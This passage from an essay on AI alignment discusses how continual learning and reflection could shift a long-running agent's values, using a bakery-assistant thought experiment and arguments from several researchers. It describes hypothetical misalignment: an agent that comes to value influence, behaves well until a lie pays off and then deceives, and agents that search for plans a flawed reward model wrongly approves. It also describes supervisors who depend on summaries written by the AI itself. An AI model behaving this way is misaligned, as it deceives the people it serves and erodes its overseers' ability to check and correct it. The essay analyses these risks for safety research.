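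The process balances simplicity against conservatism, the wish to preserve the values one already has. People seem to want simplicity much more in morality than elsewhere. Few of us, for example, look for a principle that explains why we like both olives and ice cream.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists several things that could make an agent reflect on its deepest values. Two of those values might conflict, or the agent might face a situation in which human preferences are unclear. Its picture of the world might also change, as the philosopher Derek Parfit's did when he concluded that there was no deep fact about personal identity. He then argued that we shouldn't care so much more about our own future than about other people's. Developers may also encourage reflection. In its constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine its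 core values and genuinely endorse them.

In the bakery, it could happen like this:

1. The assistant values both honesty and kindness, and has to tell a customer that a wedding cake will be late.
2. It reflects on the conflict and decides that both values are ways of giving people what they would want if they knew all the facts.
3. It saves this conclusion in its notes, or an update builds it into the weights.
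4. It applies the new principle from then on, including in cases where honesty or kindness alone would have led to a different decision.

This example is mostly benign. The assistant tactfully tells the customer the truth and offers to help. It resembles one of Ngo's hopeful examples, in which an AI combines obedience and human morality into the aim of doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. But that aim still leaves the assistant some room to overrule what its customers actually ask for.

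A harmful version could start from equally ordinary habits. Ngo suggests that an AI that values emotional connections with people, or appearing trustworthy, might come to see these as forms of gaining influence over people. Suppose the assistant remembers customers' birthdays and tries to look reliable because both have brought good ratings. If it now values influence, it will keep doing both, and its customers will notice nothing. Its behavior will change only when a lie would bring more influence than honesty, perhaps in a dispute with the council over a new shop. Ngo compares this to a politician who promises to govern well and thinks seriously about how to use power only after winning the election.

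Ngo's AI examples are hypothetical, though he gives real examples from humans. He also gives reasons to expect less of this in AI. Large neural networks have more capacity than brains, so they may have less need to simplify. Training can also make values narrower, a process he calls value concretisation. For example, if money is the only resource an AI deals with, a general desire for resources could narrow to a desire for money. An agent could also handle conflicts case by case, as people often do, without looking for a principle behind its decisions.

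If reflection does lead to new values, it matters more for an agent that keeps what it learns than for one that forgets everything when a session ends. The assistant's new value would grow out of values its developer chose, not out of rewards for sweetness and praise as the baker's did.

### Whether good judgment carries over to new situations

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues that an AI's understanding of what is good is likely to generalize further than its skills. He cites a conjecture from a paper on training language models that a reward model, which scores answers, usually performs better on new cases than the model that writes the answers.

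He thinks this is because judging is easier than doing. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and small children know what they want long before they can get it. Reward models are often a small addition to a much larger language model, which has already learned about human values from text. A cautious judge can also treat anything it is unsure about as bad, whereas an agent that has to get something done can't deal with uncertainty so simply.

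Byrnes restates the argument with his own example. He doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he knows he is against making one. Similarly, the assistant could recognise that buying the local newspaper to suppress bad reviews would be wrong, even if it had never dealt with a newspaper.

This is a good reason to expect a capable AI to understand what people want, but a weaker reason to expect it to act on that understanding. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* (2026) makes this objection by arguing that training favours simple solutions, which helps an AI stay capable in new situations more than it helps it keep acting on human values. According to the essay, confusion about what supervisors want isn't the main obstacle. Millidge himself admits that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in an agent that learns partly by habit.

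He also warns that a powerful agent could find the flaws in a reward model if it optimised directly against it. Suppose a judge wrongly approves one bad plan in every 1,000, at random. If an agent proposes ten bad plans, the chance that at least one gets through is about 1%. If it proposes 5,000, the chance is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

A judge that is reliable on ordinary plans may not be good enough for an agent that spends years searching for plans the judge will rate highly.

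A commenter on Byrnes's essay offered a better reason for optimism. Human drives respond to simple sensations such as sweetness and pain, which were all Ev could use, and goals based on sensations are easily satisfied in unintended ways. Goals based on concepts should be more likely to work as intended in new situations. Language models already have such concepts, so developers may be able to tie an AI's goals directly to the concept of honesty.

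Byrnes agrees that developers could do better than Ev in this way, but he is only slightly reassured. If people couldn't correct the agent later, the chosen concept would have to survive repeated changes in how the agent understood the world. We can learn little about this from Ev's humans, because she didn't build them that way. He also expects developers to change their methods before agents have all three ingredients of open-ended learning, and the new methods may shape an AI's motives less directly.

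Byrnes also mentions a more radical option, in which developers could give AIs humanlike social and moral drives and accept whatever the AIs came to want after learning and reflection. A change in values wouldn't always be a failure on this view. Parents can't predict what their children will value at fifty, yet most people are content to leave the future to the next generation. But we trust children partly because they share our drives, and Byrnes doesn't think current training gives AI systems anything similar by default.

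### How long the owner stays away

Pope responds to most of these worries by arguing that developers can keep supervising an AI and correct it as often as they like. Byrnes accepts that this would make a big difference. If people took part in every round of discovery, they could judge each new option as it came up, which would prevent a large gap between what the AI could do and what people had approved.

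He thinks this is how people use AI now, and that many optimists are extrapolating from it. But an AI chief executive is useful only if it can deal with things nobody predicted, and a company that stops to check every idea will be slower than one that doesn't. He also thinks testing before release can't replace supervision. He points out that he has seen plenty of human behaviour and can observe his own mind, yet has no idea what humanity will be like in the distant future. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that developers may be able to give an agent a large set of invented memories before release, but that imitating months of real experience, in which one event led to another, is much harder.

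*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) uses "slack" to mean the room an inner learner has before the outer process corrects it. An AI that receives human feedback on every answer has very little slack, while one that chooses its own training data could have a lot. The concept helps compare systems, but a commenter doubted that it would settle the argument. Pope's side expects little slack, while Yudkowsky's side thinks even a little may be too much.

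The time between checks is also an incomplete measure of supervision. The bakery's owner could phone every evening and still learn nothing useful if the assistant wrote the only summary of the day's business. In the comments on his essay, Byrnes points out that an AI that understands a subject much better than its supervisor has to decide what is relevant and how to present it. The supervisor then relies partly on the AI's values, which the supervision is supposed to check.

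### Notes or new weights

Supervision would be easier if a long-running agent kept everything it learned in plain English. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes how this might work in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). New employees often take six months to become useful, so a model that could fit six months of experience into its context might learn a job without any change to its weights.

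*Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) argues that long contexts, short notes and detailed documents can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. In one of its examples, a model has a context window of a million tokens and needs half of it for the task at hand. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of permanent notes on each, it has room for

500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

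of notes. The developer then releases a better model, which inherits the notes, compresses them and carries on. If the 50 days shrank to an hour, the essay adds, the process would be practically the same as continual learning in the weights.

Byrnes thinks notes can't support open-ended learning, such as inventing new fields of science. In the discussion under *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he imagines that developers train a language model on text from which they have removed linear algebra and everything that depends on it. They then put linear algebra textbooks in its context and ask it to solve hard problems that the books don't cover. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

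Byrnes's reason is that the ideas in linear algebra build on one another. To understand eigenvectors, a reader first has to understand matrices and how to multiply them. A student would take weeks to learn this, and her brain would change as she learned, so sentences that had been gibberish would become clear. The model's weights don't change, so each time it produces a token, it has to process the books within a fixed number of layers. Byrnes thinks this allows too few steps to build up the ideas. He argues that writing notes wouldn't help, because the model would have to process them in the same way as the books.

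Another participant replied that each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so a long chain of reasoning allows far more steps than the model has layers. They added that training could also teach a model to write explanations that suit the way it reads. For example, it might write down a good analogy for a matrix and build its next idea on that. Byrnes answered that no explanation would be good enough for a model that had never seen any linear algebra, though nobody had tested this.

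Patel also expects learning to move into the weights, for more practical reasons. Stored context can't keep growing with every user, and compressing experience helps a learner to generalise. He compares the models to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed an internship. He estimates that AI companies use 30–50% of their computing power to run models for users, which does little to improve the models.

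He points out that developers can't rehearse some kinds of work thousands of times in a simulator. Nobody can rerun an election campaign or the first ten years of a company. Agents doing this work would have to learn from a few messy real-world results. That would make the choice of learning signal especially important, because the easiest results to record would be votes and profits.

Byrnes argues that long-term learning needs some measure of success to keep it on track, and that enough learning from such a measure would dilute the good character a model got from human writing. Others reply that developers could keep training the model's character throughout, and that people often interpret new experiences in ways that strengthen the values they already have. Byrnes doubts that character training would keep working, because it relies on the model connecting words such as "honest" with what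 human writers mean by them, and that connection may weaken as learning changes the weights.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that learning through readable notes could be enough for most office work, while the hardest research, such as finding cures for cancer, might need unlimited changes to the weights. Companies might then keep their riskiest agents in-house, where experts could watch them. But according to the essay, developers will probably release open versions eventually, and anyone could run those without supervision.

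### The five questions for long-running agents

The answers depend mostly on how closely people supervise the agent, how strong its starting values are, and who sets its learning signal. Pope and Byrnes disagree mainly about supervision, and Millidge and Byrnes about starting values. The learning signal gets less attention, but it could determine the outcome when the other two are uncertain. An assistant with fairly good values and an absent owner might do well for years if it learned from customers' considered opinions of the cakes they received, but badly if it learned only from profit.

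| Question | If developers stay involved | If nobody checks for years |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Good values from training, which developers can strengthen when they weaken. | The same values, but they have to survive new options and the agent's own reflection without help. |
| Learning signal | Developers choose it and fix it when it rewards the wrong thing. | Whatever is easiest to record, such as profit, or the agent's own judgment. |
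| Ratio of inner to outer learning | Low, because people correct the agent often. | High, and it rises for as long as they stay away. |
| Correction | Possible, if people understand what the agent has learned. | None until someone returns, and difficult by then. |
| Accumulation | Yes, but people can remove bad lessons before others build on them. | Yes, with later lessons resting on earlier ones that nobody has checked. |

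We can put a rough figure on the ratio by reusing the earlier assumption about Composer, that live updates use 2.2 trillion tokens every 90 days. At that rate, an agent's learning in use would match the 36 trillion tokens of Qwen3's original training after

36 / 2.2 × 90 ≈ 1,470 days,

or about four years. When the bakery's owner came home after five, the assistant would have learned from more text in the job than in its original training.

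A saved copy of the original weights would still restore the values the developer tested. But the restored assistant would know nothing about the staff the newer version had hired, the loans it had taken out or the software it had written to run the shops. So the owner might keep the newer version despite some doubts about what it had come to value.
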